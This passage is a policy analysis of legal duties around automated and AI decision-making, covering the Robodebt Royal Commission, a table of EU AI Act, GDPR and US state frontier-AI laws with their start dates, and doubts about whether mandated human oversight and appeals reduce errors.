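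The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, a body with power to audit those decisions, and publication of important first-tier rulings. It also recommended that departments open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

Acceptance hasn't solved the problem. When the Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, only two had an agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal decisions. In October that year, the Department of Social Services announced that it would recalculate another group of debts using its own reading of the law, although a recent tribunal decision had cast doubt on its method.

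### What the law requires

Several laws now require parts of an assurance case. Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for benefits (Annex III) and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed many of these duties.

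| Law | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Suppliers of high-risk systems must tell the organisations that use them about accuracy, limits and known risks | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override it and stop it | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Suppliers must monitor how a high-risk system performs throughout its life | 2 August 2026 on the general timetable |
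| AI Act, Article 86 | People can ask what part an Annex III system played in a decision that seriously affects them | 2 August 2026 on the general timetable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions | 25 May 2018 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
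| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must report such incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year | 2028, a year after the law takes effect |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, but the dates for Articles 72 and 86 are less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13 and 14 but not Articles 72 and 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that 2 August 2026 is still the date for everything the amendment didn't postpone. But Articles 72 and 86 apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed sections, so the two articles may have little practical effect before December 2027.

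Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows fully automated decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves room for dispute about how much a human must contribute. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still awaiting approval in July 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

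Articles 22 and 86 both concern decisions, so they offer little help to a tenant who never applies for a benefit because a chatbot told her she wouldn't qualify. Nobody has made a decision about her. A chatbot that only explains the rules may not count as high-risk either. In that case, the council's own complaints team may be her most useful remedy.

The American laws in New York, California and Illinois have a different purpose. They address severe harm and apply to companies that build the most powerful models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in a US state. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone, but it wouldn't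 cover thousands of wrong answers about housing benefit.

Most of these duties are too new for anyone to know whether they work. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet, and neither do the audit requirements in Illinois. The EU will publish technical standards, and the law will presume that a supplier who follows them complies with the Act. Following a standard may make a system better, but it doesn't show how many people the system misleads.

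There is particular reason to doubt that human oversight will work just because a law requires it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In experiments, people who could reject a system's suggestions still followed many wrong ones. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, went on for years even though the country already had an ombudsman, free tribunal reviews and courts.

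The evidence for letting people challenge decisions is better, though incomplete. Appeals clearly help many of the people who make them, and insurers seem to review refusals more carefully when an independent reviewer comes next. It is much less clear whether appeals make the original decisions more accurate. Before the duties begin in December 2027, European regulators could audit random samples of decisions and record how many were wrong. Without those figures, it will be hard to tell whether the duties reduced errors.
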